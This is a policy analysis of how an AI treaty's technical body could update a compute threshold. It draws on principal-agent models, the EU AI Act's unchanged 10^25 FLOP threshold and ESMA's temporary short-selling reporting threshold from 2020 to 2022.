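In *The Joint-Decision Trap*, Scharpf compares German federalism with European integration. He argues that when governments take part directly in central decisions and in effect need unanimity, they will systematically reach worse results than they could have, unless they treat the matter as a shared problem instead of bargaining over it. A persistence rule stops an outdated threshold from surviving merely because the states disagree, but the new threshold can then survive for the same reason. As Pollack notes, an agent can drift far from what its principals want if they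 cannot assemble the votes to correct it.

The lapse rule leaves the technical body with more power when the old threshold is so bad that every state wants to move it. If the treaty's number had been 27, which is too high even for C, all three states would have confirmed any value between 25.4 and 27. They would not have confirmed 25.3, so a technical body that cares about lasting results would probably issue a number slightly above 25.4 instead. Sasso finds similar behaviour in a model where one legislator delegates as insurance against losing power. The agent in that model picks a policy that both the present and the future decision-maker will want to keep.

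### Limiting the size of a change

*Sovereignty and Delegation in International Organizations* (Epstein and O'Halloran 2007) measures discretion as the greatest distance, *d*, that an international body may move policy from the status quo. When *d* is zero, there is no delegation.

If the treaty allows changes of up to a factor of three, *d* is about 0.48. The technical body could then lower a threshold of 26 only to 25.52, or 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Under the persistence rule with consensus, the range of values that would last shrinks from 24.5–26.2, which spans a factor of 50, to 25.52–26.2, which spans a factor of slightly less than five. The worst result for C is 0.68 away from its ideal point, compared with 1.7 before, so C may well accept a persistence rule with this limit.

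The drafters would have to measure the cap from the last threshold that the states approved. If they measured it from the latest interim value, the technical body could lower the threshold to 24.5 in four changes, passing through 25.52, 25.05 and 24.57.

But a firm cap also limits how long the technical body can keep up with the technology. At Epoch AI's best guess for the rate of efficiency gains, technical progress would offset a factor of three in about six months. If the states were still deadlocked after that, the threshold would start to go out of date again. The drafters could let the cap widen slowly during a deadlock, but this would give the technical body more power the longer the states disagree.

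### Where the model could mislead

The model assumes that everyone knows what everyone else wants. In a real negotiation, C could exaggerate its preferred threshold to get a better deal, and the technical body might misjudge what a majority will accept. If the body issued 23.9 under the lapse rule with a yes-or-no majority vote, B would vote against it and the threshold would return to 26. The same mistake would do less harm under persistence with consensus, because all three states would agree to raise the threshold from 23.9 to 24.5.

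The states might also trade across issues. Epstein and O'Halloran note that a government with a veto may accept a change it dislikes in return for concessions later. C could agree to confirm 25.3 if A and B relaxed some other part of the treaty, so a lapse rule with consensus does not always bring back the old number. C still has the stronger position under that rule, since it gets what it wants if the talks fail. Under persistence, the advantage shifts to A and B because 25.3 stays in force without an agreement.

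The technical body may not be neutral either. *A Political Economy of International Organizations* (Malis, Rosendorff and Smith, 2024) models a body that recommends which development projects to finance. Its secretariat favours the most powerful state even though their interests differ, and greater expertise limits the bias. In the compute example, suppose the evidence supports 25.3 but the body issues 25.9 to please C. Under persistence with consensus, A and B could not lower the threshold without C's agreement. A persistence rule therefore makes any bias in the technical body last longer, whether it favours higher or lower thresholds.

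The possibility of withdrawal also limits the body's power, which the table does not show. Epstein and O'Halloran assume that a country stays in an organisation only while it is at least as well off as it would be outside, and that each member benefits from the others' membership. If the departure of any of certain countries would make the organisation collapse, the body can go only as far as the least willing of them will accept. Their example is UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, which the United States left in 1984 and the United Kingdom left the following year in a dispute over press freedom and the agency's politics. Over the next decade, UNESCO toned down its rhetoric and reorganised, and both countries eventually returned.

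If C would leave the AI treaty once the threshold fell more than 1.0 below its ideal point, the technical body could not safely set the threshold below 25.2, even if the clause allowed it. The interim value of 25.3 would be just above that limit. If C would tolerate a gap of only 0.8, it would leave at 25.3. A threat to leave would constrain the body much more if it came from the United States or China, which Scher and colleagues consider indispensable, than if it came from a small country with no large developers.

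Finally, the model assumes that the states' preferences stay fixed while the interim value is in force. C prefers 25.3 to 26 once its ideal point falls below 25.65, halfway between them, and safety tests or technical progress might move it that far. If C wants the threshold to mark a fixed level of capability, its ideal point falls by 1.0 a year at Epoch AI's best guess, and C would start to prefer 25.3 after six to seven months. At the older estimate of a threefold gain each year, this would take about fourteen months. Thirty days, the period in the MIRI drafts, is too short for the change to make much difference. If C instead wants the threshold to keep pace with the largest training runs, its ideal point rises and it continues to prefer 26.

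New evidence could also show that the cut was unnecessary. Suppose tests convince B that 26 was safe all along, but A still wants 24.5. Under a lapse rule with consensus, the old threshold returns without A's agreement, whereas under persistence with consensus, A alone can keep the threshold at 25.3.

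## The European Commission's power to move the 10^25 threshold, and its record

The European Union already has a compute threshold in force, the AI Act's 10^25 FLOP figure, and since August 2024 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to change it without a new law. Two years later the Commission had not used that power, although France, Germany and the experts who drafted the EU's code of practice wanted a change, and a study for the Commission's science service supported one.

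The Commission's process is slower than the emergency clause in the MIRI drafts, because the European Parliament and the Council of member states' ministers normally have at least three months to object before a new value becomes binding. The Commission is also a political executive, so a new value would not be an interim one set by experts. The waiting period is not why the threshold has stayed the same, since the Commission has not yet submitted a new value to Parliament and the Council.

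### What happens above and below the threshold

Under *Article 51*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, a general-purpose model counts as one "with systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. According to Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, the developer must then reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure and test it, including by trying to make it misbehave.

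*Article 52* in the European Commission's consolidated text gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after crossing the threshold or learning that it will. With the notification, the developer can argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the classification stands. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, the argument must rest on the model's capabilities (Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

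The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria in an annex to the Act that include the size of the training data, the number of users, and how autonomous the model is. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a biology model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

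These exceptions limit the harm from an outdated threshold. But each one requires a separate decision, so the more outdated the threshold becomes, the more cases the Commission has to examine.

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds when this is necessary for them to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act lets the Commission change or add to non-essential parts of a law. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out, the Act has no formula for automatic adjustment, so the Commission has to choose when to change the threshold and what the new value will be. It can raise or lower the threshold by any amount.

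Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls the figure an "initial threshold" that should change over time. It also partly explains the threshold's purpose by defining high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That standard rises as those models improve, but the recital also lists better algorithms among the reasons to adjust the threshold. The Commission has more guidance than it would under a treaty that never stated the threshold's purpose, but it still has to judge which trend matters more.

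### From a draft to a binding number

*Article 97*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the Commission to consult experts chosen by each member state before it raises the threshold, for example to 10^26 FLOP. The AI Board, made up of member state representatives, also discusses draft delegated acts, according to the Commission's description of the Board's role. Neither the experts nor the Board can stop the Commission from raising the threshold.

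The Commission then adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council at the same time. If it did so on 1 March 2027, they would have until 1 June to object, and either could extend the period to 1 September. The threshold would remain at 10^25 throughout. If neither objected, the new value would take effect. It could take effect earlier only if both told the Commission that they would not object.

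Blocking the change would be difficult. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, it would take a majority of all members of Parliament, currently 361 of 720, or a qualified majority in the Council. Because the Council would not be voting on a Commission proposal, a qualified majority would mean at least 20 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population.

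Parliament and the Council can reject the Commission's number but cannot amend it. In the three-state model, a yes-or-no vote gave the technical body considerable influence over the result, and the Commission has a similar advantage. It has even more control over whether the threshold changes at all, because a government that wants 10^26 has to persuade the Commission to propose either that number or new legislation, which normally only the Commission can propose.

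The Commission's power to change the threshold runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes renewal at least three months before the end. The Commission must report on its use of the power nine months before the end, around the start of November 2028. A new threshold has no expiry date. Either institution can revoke the power at any time, but delegated acts already in force remain valid. If the Council revoked the power because it disliked a new threshold, that threshold would stay in force and the Council would lose the quickest way to change it.

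By Epoch AI's central estimates, frontier training compute grows by a factor of about 1.5 during a three-month objection period, and efficiency by about 1.8. A threshold that was right when adopted would therefore be slightly out of date when it took effect. This error is small compared with the tenfold increase that Erben and colleagues recommended to the EU, but it could matter if the Commission were lowering the threshold in response to a newly discovered danger.

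### What counts as non-essential

Article 290 lets the legislature delegate only "non-essential elements" of a law, and the law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the delegation. In a 2012 case about patrols at sea borders, the EU's Court of Justice held that rules requiring political choices that belong to the legislature are essential, so the executive cannot make them.

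In the AI Act, the legislature gave developers of the most capable models extra duties and let the Commission update the number that helps to identify those models. Raising the number to 10^26 FLOP seems well within that power. But if the Commission raised it to 10^30, the presumption would apply to no models, and opponents could argue in court that the Commission had abolished part of the law. The Commission also could not use a delegated act under Article 51(3) to turn the extra duties into a ban on training.

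The distinction is harder to apply to a treaty that bans runs above its threshold, because the number then determines which research is lawful and a developer has no chance to show that its model is harmless. An expert might see a cut from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP as a technical correction, while a government whose companies were training models in that range might see it as a new prohibition. The treaty's drafters would face the same objection, even though EU law does not bind them. If the treaty stated the threshold's purpose and set a minimum value for it, the technical body's task would look less like legislation.

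### Two faster procedures

EU law has two procedures that would let the Commission act first and hear objections afterwards. One is the urgent delegated act, which takes effect immediately. If Parliament or the Council objects within the usual period, the Commission must repeal it. The EU's animal health law allows these acts because a disease can spread far in three months.

The other is the immediately applicable implementing act. Implementing acts set uniform rules for carrying out a law, and the Commission normally submits a draft to a committee of member states first. In an emergency it may adopt the act before consulting the committee, but it must do so within 14 days. If the committee gives a negative opinion under the stricter of its two procedures, the Commission must repeal the act at once. Otherwise the act lasts up to six months, unless the underlying law sets a different period.

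| Procedure | When the new rule binds | If nobody objects | Can it change the 10^25 figure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary delegated act | After three to six months, or sooner if Parliament and the Council both agree not to object | It stays in force | Yes |
| Urgent delegated act | Immediately | It stays in force | No |
| Immediately applicable implementing act | Immediately | It usually ends within six months | No |

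An immediately applicable implementing act is much like an interim value under a lapse rule, with six months instead of the thirty days in the MIRI drafts. An urgent delegated act follows a persistence rule. Both procedures are available only where a law provides for them, and the AI Act provides neither for its compute threshold. Article 97 has no urgency clause. An implementing act could not change the figure anyway, because the figure is in the text of the Act, which the Commission can amend only by delegated act.

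Even if the AI Act included one of these procedures, the Commission would issue the new value. A treaty that gave this power to scientists or a secretariat would delegate more than the Act does, and EU law limits how much discretion an expert agency may have.

The Commission can respond quickly to a single dangerous model. If tests showed that a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP could help someone build a biological weapon, the Commission could designate that model without waiting for Parliament or the Council. But it would have to designate each similar model separately, and only after somebody had identified it. Lowering the threshold would cover all of them, including models still in training.

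### The review since January 2025

In a paper dated 20 January 2025, before the rules for general-purpose models had begun to apply, the French government urged the Commission to update the threshold and the criteria for classifying models by 2 August that year (Bertuzzi and Comte, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*, 2025). The paper was France's contribution to a wider plan to simplify EU law, and it also asked for a "balanced" implementation of the AI Act and more support for European AI companies, which include the French developer Mistral.

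That same month, the Chinese developer DeepSeek became widely known for a model that it said it had trained at a fraction of the usual cost. A few months later, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Pinsent Masons that many models had probably crossed the threshold, but that DeepSeek had also shown that developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. He said the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, was consulting scientists, industry and others about what to do.

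On 10 July 2025, the Commission published the final code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the rules. The independent experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter issued a statement, which appears at the top of the *Safety & Security Chapter* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. They had written the chapter assuming that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the rules for systemic risk. They warned that the threshold might soon cover far more than the most advanced models, and they listed four options for the Commission: "updating" the threshold, giving developers a quick way to contest the presumption, using thresholds based on something besides compute, and publicly stating its enforcement priorities.

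The statement's argument suggests raising the threshold, although it does not specify a direction. MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025) describes it as a call for a higher threshold. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, recalls that the chairs had publicly suggested 10^26 FLOP. The statement also proposes emergency updates that would take effect immediately in "very rare and exceptional cases", but only for the voluntary code.

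By the end of July, the Commission was planning to brief the member states on an update to the threshold at the AI Board meeting on 18 September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). The Commission preferred to keep the question separate from its broader simplification of digital law. The meeting was then moved to 24 October because the Commission was behind on an industrial AI strategy and national authorities were not ready (Bertuzzi, *EU decision on pausing parts of AI Act pushed back*, 2025).

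In October the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, released six outside studies on how to classify general-purpose models, one of them on compute thresholds (MLex, *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation*, 2025). The Joint Research Centre (2025) expected the findings to inform policy under the AI Act. The compute study, by Erben and colleagues, recommended a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and argued for it in detail.

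In February 2026 the press obtained an internal list of the Commission's priorities for the year. The headline of LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) includes a review of the compute threshold among them. The top priority was procedural rules for enforcing the Act, including safeguards and fines. The Commission gave low priority to the criteria for designating models with systemic risk, as Bertuzzi also reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026). The existing criteria still apply, but the Commission did not treat improving them as urgent, even though designation could make up for a poor threshold.

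Despite a review, the Commission had still not committed to an update, Bertuzzi reported on 9 April in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The threshold reflected the technology of 2023, and tens of models were likely to cross it in the following months.

Parliament and the Council could have addressed the threshold themselves when they amended the AI Act in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026) simplified several parts of the Act and gave the Commission two further powers to adopt delegated acts. The amended Article 97 keeps the Commission's power over the compute threshold on the same terms as before, with no urgency clause and no deadline for an update.

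*Beyond Training* lists the 10^25 threshold as in force in September 2026, and it appears to have still been in force in early December. Any delegated act the Commission adopted after 5 September would still have been in its objection period on 5 December, unless Parliament and the Council had both said they would not object. There was no public sign of such an act.

### The scientific panel

The Commission did not appoint the expert panel that the AI Act requires until June 2026, almost two years after the Act took effect. The panel has 60 members, who serve in a personal capacity for renewable 24-month terms, and no more than three may come from any one country. Most are academics, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. The members include Yoshua Bengio, whom Bertuzzi names among the supporters of a revised threshold, and Marius Hobbhahn, who has proposed using benchmark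 scores instead of compute.

The panel's strongest formal power is the "qualified alert". Under *Article 90* in the European Commission's version, the panel can send one to the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. At least a simple majority of the members must support the alert (Springlex, *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, 2025), or at least 31 members if all 60 seats are filled. The alert must identify the developer's point of contact, describe the facts and give reasons.

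After an alert, the Commission "may" use its powers to investigate, once it has informed the AI Board. It may also designate the model, but the panel cannot make it do so. An alert is about a particular model, so the panel cannot use one to trigger a change in the threshold. The panel can advise the AI Office on how to classify models and could recommend a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but the Commission would be free to ignore that advice.

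The panel's early work has been mostly about incidents and specific dangers. It held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping human control, then contributed questions about recent cases, which the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. At its second regular meeting, on 23 November, it discussed evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. The compute threshold does not appear in the European Commission's summary, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, but the AI Office invited members to suggest topics for future work.

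### Why the number has not moved

Technical caution is the explanation with the most direct support, because Regnier described the conflicting trends on the record. Simply raising the threshold could also have left one of the world's most capable models outside the presumption. GPT-5 took about 10^26 FLOP to train, roughly a fifth of Grok 4's compute. Erben and colleagues proposed a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and given the errors in compute estimates, GPT-5 might have fallen below it.

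The Commission could have dealt with this by raising the threshold and designating any advanced model that fell below it. Erben and colleagues relied on that combination when they recommended 10^26. Caution is a better explanation for the long review in 2025 than for the following year, when the Commission had their advice and postponed work on the designation criteria.

Frequent changes to the threshold make large training runs hard to plan, so concern for legal certainty could also favour delay. That concern is stronger for a cut, which would impose new duties on companies that had planned to stay below the threshold. An increase mostly removes duties, so the Commission could have raised the threshold once before its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 without disrupting many developers' plans.

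Political pressure does not explain the Commission's inaction well, because most of the known pressure, including from France and Germany, was for a higher threshold. The American government was attacking EU technology rules, and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had promised to cut red tape for AI. Pinsent Masons thought in 2025 that an increase would fit that agenda well. The Commission may have worried that an increase would look like a concession to industry. Such a worry would be consistent with its wish to keep the threshold separate from the simplification package, but there is little direct evidence of it.

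Lack of staff is a more convincing explanation. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began. A year earlier, the code's chairs had called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. They praised the existing staff but said that urgent deadlines kept them so busy that it was "nobody's job" to follow the frontier and work out what it meant for the office. A small team has good reason to want a higher threshold, which would leave it fewer models to supervise, but it also has to find time to prepare the change.

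Staffing matters more because the AI Act sets no date for an update. The procedural rules for enforcement had to be ready for August 2026, but the threshold has to change only "when necessary", and the Commission decides when that is. Waiting also did fairly little harm, since developers could contest the presumption and the Commission could decide which cases to pursue first. Together, these reasons seem to explain the delay better than disagreement among the member states does.

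A technical body under a treaty could be slow for the same reasons. Neither a thirty-day emergency power nor a persistence rule helps if the body doesn't issue a new value. But it might act sooner than the Commission, because it would have fewer other duties and an outdated number would do more harm under a ban. The drafters could make this more likely by requiring the body to publish, every six months, either a new value or its reasons for keeping the old one.

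The EU's experience with hormone-disrupting chemicals suggests that a deadline helps, though not always quickly. A law on biocides, such as disinfectants and insecticides, gave the Commission until 13 December 2013 to adopt delegated acts with scientific criteria for identifying hormone disruptors. The Commission missed the deadline, arguing that it first had to assess the criteria's impact. Sweden sued, and in December 2015 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law. The Commission adopted the criteria in September 2017, almost four years late. A government that sued over the compute threshold would have a harder case, because it would first have to prove that an update was necessary.

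## A temporary threshold set by an expert agency: European short selling, 2020 to 2022

In March 2020, as share prices collapsed at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency, halved the threshold above which traders must report their bets against a company. ESMA did not have to wait for the Commission, the Parliament or the Council, and the new threshold applied to traders throughout the EU on the day ESMA published it. The lower threshold expired after a year, and the old one applied again for more than ten months until the Commission made the reduction permanent.

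ESMA did much of what an AI treaty's technical body would do with an interim compute threshold, under a law that the EU's highest court had already upheld. It is closer to governments than a scientific committee would be, because the heads of the national market regulators make these decisions as the voting members of its Board of Supervisors. The stakes were also lower, since traders above the new threshold had to file a report, whereas developers above a treaty's threshold might have to stop training.

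### What traders have to report

A short seller sells shares it does not own, usually after borrowing them, and hopes to buy them back more cheaply. Short selling can correct the price of an overvalued company, but regulators worry that in a panic it drives prices down further. EU law requires traders to report large net short positions, which are roughly their bets against a company minus their holdings in it. In early 2020, a trader had to notify the national regulator when its position reached 0.2 per cent of the company's share capital, and again at every further 0.1 per cent. At 0.5 per cent, the position became public.

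For a company worth €10 billion, the old threshold of 0.2 per cent was €20 million. A hedge fund with a net short position of €15 million did not have to report it until the threshold fell to 0.1 per cent, or €10 million.

The Commission can change the 0.2 per cent figure by delegated act, the same slow procedure that applies to the AI Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold. ESMA has a faster route under Article 28 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 236/2012* (2012).

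### The conditions on the emergency power

Article 28 lets ESMA require reports of net short positions and restrict or ban short selling. It can act only if a threat to the proper functioning of financial markets or to the stability of the financial system has cross-border effects, and national regulators have not dealt with it adequately. ESMA then has to weigh how much the measure would help, whether traders could exploit differences between national rules, and whether the measure would disproportionately harm the market.

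Before acting, ESMA consults the European Systemic Risk Board, an EU body that monitors risks to the financial system as a whole. ESMA gives national regulators 24 hours' notice, or less if that is impossible, and it must publish its reasons and evidence. The measure covers only transactions made after it takes effect, and it expires after three months unless ESMA renews it under the same conditions.

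This power is narrower than the emergency clause in the MIRI drafts in one way. ESMA can only add duties and restrictions, so it could not have raised the threshold. The power is broader in that no political body has to confirm the measure, ESMA can renew it for as long as the conditions hold, and the law does not cap the size of a change. ESMA chose a threshold of 0.1 per cent, but it could have required reports of positions as small as 0.01 per cent.

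### From Friday to Monday

On Friday 13 March 2020, after share prices fell steeply the day before, Spain banned short selling in 69 shares and Italy in 85. Both bans lasted one day. ESMA lowered the reporting threshold on Monday 16 March, using market data up to Sunday. The Euro Stoxx 50, the main index of large eurozone companies, had fallen about 30 per cent since 20 February.

ESMA (2020) argued that one-day bans could not deal with a continuing threat and that no national regulator had lowered the reporting threshold. It described its lower threshold as a preliminary step that would help regulators judge whether they needed stricter measures. The extra reports went only to regulators. ESMA exempted market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell so that trading can continue. The Systemic Risk Board raised no objection.

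Over the next two days, Spain, Italy, France, Belgium, Greece and Austria went further and restricted new short positions, all until 18 May. ESMA could have imposed an EU-wide ban but left bans to national regulators.

### Three renewals and an expiry

ESMA renewed the lower threshold in June, September and December 2020. Its own figures show that the markets had recovered a good deal by then.

| ESMA's decision | Euro Stoxx 50 compared with 20 February 2020 | Expected volatility (VSTOXX index, about 14 on 20 February) |
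|---|---|---|
| 16 March 2020: cut to 0.1% | −30% | 74 |
| 10 June 2020: renewed from 17 June | −13% | 28 |
| 16 September 2020: renewed from 18 September | −14% | 29 |
| 16 December 2020: renewed from 19 December | −8% | 22 |
| 15 March 2021: not renewed, expired 19 March | +2% (on 29 March) | 18 (on 29 March) |

ESMA's reasons for keeping the threshold changed as the market data improved. In June, ESMA (2020) relied partly on the high price of insuring against corporate defaults. By September, that price had fallen by 17 to 28 per cent. ESMA argued in *European Securities and Markets Authority Decision (EU) 2020/1689* (2020) that the European Central Bank's bond purchases had made the price less informative, and that share prices were a better guide. Share prices then jumped in November on news of a vaccine. In the December renewal, ESMA (2020) gave more weight to the wider economy, including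 a forecast that the eurozone's output would shrink by 7.8 per cent that year.

Each of these arguments is reasonable, but together they suggest that an agency with enough indicators to choose from can usually find one that supports a renewal. The condition about national regulators also became easier to meet once ESMA had acted. In June, ESMA observed that none of them had lowered the threshold on their own, because they could rely on its decision.

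Even so, ESMA eventually concluded in March 2021 that markets "no longer" resembled the emergency that the law required, according to its announcement, carried by Mondo Visione as *ESMA To Allow Decision On Reporting Of Net Short Position Of 0.1%* (2021). The threshold therefore returned to 0.2 per cent on 20 March.

### The ten-month gap

ESMA still preferred a threshold of 0.1 per cent. On 13 May 2021 it asked the Commission, in *Opinion for the adjustment of the threshold set out in Article 5(2)* (2021), to make that threshold permanent. The Commission agreed and adopted *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/27* (2021) on 27 September. Parliament and the Council had until 27 December to object, according to the FMA, Austria's financial regulator. The regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 11 January 2022, and the lower threshold applied again from 31 January, as ESMA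 explained in *How to report the NSPs under the new reporting threshold of 0.1%* (2022).

Traders therefore went back to the old threshold for about ten and a half months before returning to the new one. ESMA took almost eight weeks of that time to send its opinion, and the Commission took nearly twenty more to act on it. The objection period added thirteen weeks, and publication and entry into force took another five.

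Much of the gap was avoidable. The main analysis in ESMA's opinion used data that ended on 12 June 2020, eleven months before ESMA sent the opinion. If ESMA had sent it at the end of that June and every later step had taken just as long, the permanent rule would have applied from 20 March 2021, the day after the emergency measure expired. ESMA would have had less experience of the new threshold in June 2020, but it could have started the process during either of the next two renewals and still shortened the gap considerably.

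An AI treaty could prevent such a gap with a bridging clause. If the technical body formally proposed making an interim value permanent, that value would stay in force until the states voted, up to a fixed limit. A nine-month limit would have covered the whole EU procedure from ESMA's opinion to the permanent rule. Without a limit, the body could extend any interim value indefinitely just by filing a proposal.

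### What the lower threshold achieved and cost

Regulators saw many more positions under the lower threshold. Between March and June 2020, positions from 0.1 up to 0.2 per cent made up about 40 per cent of all reported net short positions, and between 23 and 33 per cent of their market value. The renewal decisions give much lower figures of 11 to 13 per cent because ESMA measured the proportion of shares whose reported positions fell in that range, rather than counting individual positions.

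ESMA estimated that fewer than 500 additional traders would have to report. This was probably too high, since ESMA could not always tell when reports in different countries came from the same firm. However, the permanent rule would also cover shares on smaller trading venues that the emergency measure had left out. ESMA called the extra cost negligible because traders who already sold short had systems in place and hardly anyone had failed to comply.

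All of these figures come from ESMA, which wanted the change. It held no public consultation and did no full cost-benefit analysis because it said the matter was urgent, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the age of its data. The British government also made 0.1 per cent permanent after Brexit, but went back to 0.2 per cent in February 2024 to reduce the reporting burden on firms, so it evidently did not consider that burden trivial.

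It is much less clear whether the lower threshold made markets safer. ESMA's opinion measures what regulators could see, but does not estimate how many disorderly price falls they prevented as a result. Six countries also restricted short selling during the first two months, which would make it hard to isolate the reporting rule's effect.

During the pandemic, the emergency measure gave ESMA a year of evidence on a lower threshold that it could not have obtained otherwise. ESMA had reviewed the 0.2 per cent threshold in 2013 and 2017 and found it adequate both times, but had no lower threshold to compare it with because none had ever applied. Only ten market participants commented on the question in 2017.

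A temporary cut to a compute reporting threshold could work as a trial in the same way. If the technical body lowered the threshold from 10^23 to 10^22 FLOP for three months, it would learn roughly how many runs are in that range and who carries them out. It would learn much less from lowering a threshold above which runs are banned, because developers would cancel those runs or hide them.

### Why the courts allowed it

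EU law has restricted this kind of delegation since 1958, when the Court of Justice ruled for Meroni, an Italian steel company that objected to paying a levy on scrap metal. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had left the running of the levy to bodies set up under private law.

According to Patrin (2021), the Court distinguished between delegating narrow executive powers and delegating a wide discretion that could amount to making economic policy. Delegating narrow powers changes little, because the delegating authority has already made the important choices. With a wide discretion, the delegate makes those choices instead, which the Court called "an actual transfer of responsibility".

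Under a compute treaty, calculating whether a run exceeds 10^24 FLOP would be an executive task, but deciding what the threshold is for would be much closer to making policy.

The United Kingdom opposed Article 28 during the legislative process and lost. In May 2012 it sued to have the article struck down. It relied on *Meroni* to argue that ESMA had received a very large measure of political discretion. It also argued that the legislature had used the wrong legal basis, Article 114 of the EU's main treaty, which allows laws that harmonise national rules for the single market.

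In September 2013 Niilo Jääskinen, the Advocate General advising the Court on the case, recommended annulling Article 28 because he objected to its legal basis. ESMA could overrule a national regulator that disagreed with it, and in his view that replaced national decisions instead of harmonising them. He suggested Article 352, which requires every member state to agree, according to the summary in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-270/12* (2013). That would have given Britain a veto over ESMA's power.

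Jääskinen saw no problem with the delegation itself, because he thought the legislature had made the essential value judgements and had adequately limited ESMA's powers. But European Law Blog's *The legal limits to 'agencification' in the EU* (2014) quotes his warning that agencies might become "uncontrollable centres of arbitrary power".

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014) upheld Article 28 in full on 22 January 2014. The Court found that ESMA's powers were "precisely delineated and amenable to judicial review", pointing to the two conditions, the factors ESMA must weigh, the duty to consult and notify, and the review every three months. It also held that the legislature could use Article 114 as the legal basis for a last-resort mechanism for the whole EU, even one that issued decisions to individual traders.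 The Court added that the EU treaties expressly allow agencies to adopt general rules, and that this field required specific technical expertise.

The Court and its Advocate General disagreed about whether a majority of governments could create the power over Britain's objection, but they agreed that an agency could hold it. An AI treaty would mostly avoid their disagreement, because it would bind only the states that joined it. Their agreement is more useful to the treaty's drafters, because it rested on detailed limits in the regulation's text. The emergency clause in the MIRI drafts has a single broad condition, that inaction would pose a security risk. Its thirty-day limit is stricter than ESMA's three months, but the clause would probably have difficulty meeting the Court's standard because it gives a judge so little to check.

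### What an AI treaty could copy

ESMA's strict trigger ended a measure that, two months later, the agency wanted to make permanent. A compute treaty could use a similar trigger for sudden discoveries, such as tests showing that models below the threshold can help someone build a weapon. The trigger would work badly when efficiency gains gradually make the threshold outdated, because those gains are not an emergency on any particular day, however much they add up to over a year.

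ESMA faced the same problem in 2021, when it thought the old threshold was wrong but could no longer call the situation an emergency. It also warned that in a real crisis an emergency cut "may come too late", because regulators would have no detailed data from before the cut.

The treaty could also let the technical body act once the measured compute needed for a fixed capability had halved since the states last approved a threshold. At Epoch AI's best guess for efficiency gains, this would take just under four months. Outsiders could check such a finding more easily than a claim about security, although the efficiency estimates are so uncertain that there would still be plenty to dispute.

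ESMA's small step would also be worth copying, provided the treaty makes a limit on the size of changes compulsory. ESMA halved the threshold once, to 0.1 per cent, and kept it there through every renewal. A technical body responding to steady technical progress would have a reason to cut its threshold at each renewal, so the limit would have to apply to the total change since the states last approved a threshold.

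Because ESMA had to justify every renewal in public, outsiders can see how its arguments shifted, but this duty did not stop them from shifting. A treaty could let the technical body renew a value twice on its own and require the governing council to confirm any further renewal. Under that rule, ESMA would have needed political approval in December 2020, when markets were recovering and its case was weaker than before.

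Article 28 also protects transactions traders have already made. The MIRI drafts have no equivalent for training runs already under way when the threshold falls. Exempting all of these runs would be risky, since one might be the reason for the cut. The treaty could let existing runs continue by default but allow the technical body to pause a particular run if it has evidence of danger.

### What depended on the EU

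Judicial review was one of the two parts of the Court's test for ESMA's powers, and member states cannot opt out of the Court's jurisdiction. Britain sued over those powers, lost and remained bound by the law. Neither the United States nor China accepts the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so an AI treaty would probably need its own review panel, and both countries might insist that its findings be advisory. The conditions on an interim value would then restrain the technical body much less, because nobody could force it to withdraw a value that violated those conditions.

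The EU also has an elected parliament, which helped write Article 28 and could have objected to the permanent threshold but had no veto over the emergency measure. A conference of the treaty's parties could similarly approve or reject a permanent compute threshold, but its members would all represent governments.

ESMA's threshold could take effect quickly partly because it operated within a shared legal order. The decision bound traders as soon as it was published online, and national regulators already had the staff and systems to receive the reports. A treaty normally binds governments, which then have to impose the rule on their developers. If each government had to pass a new law first, an interim value could expire before any developer had to obey it. States could avoid this by writing national laws that refer to whatever threshold is in force under the treaty.

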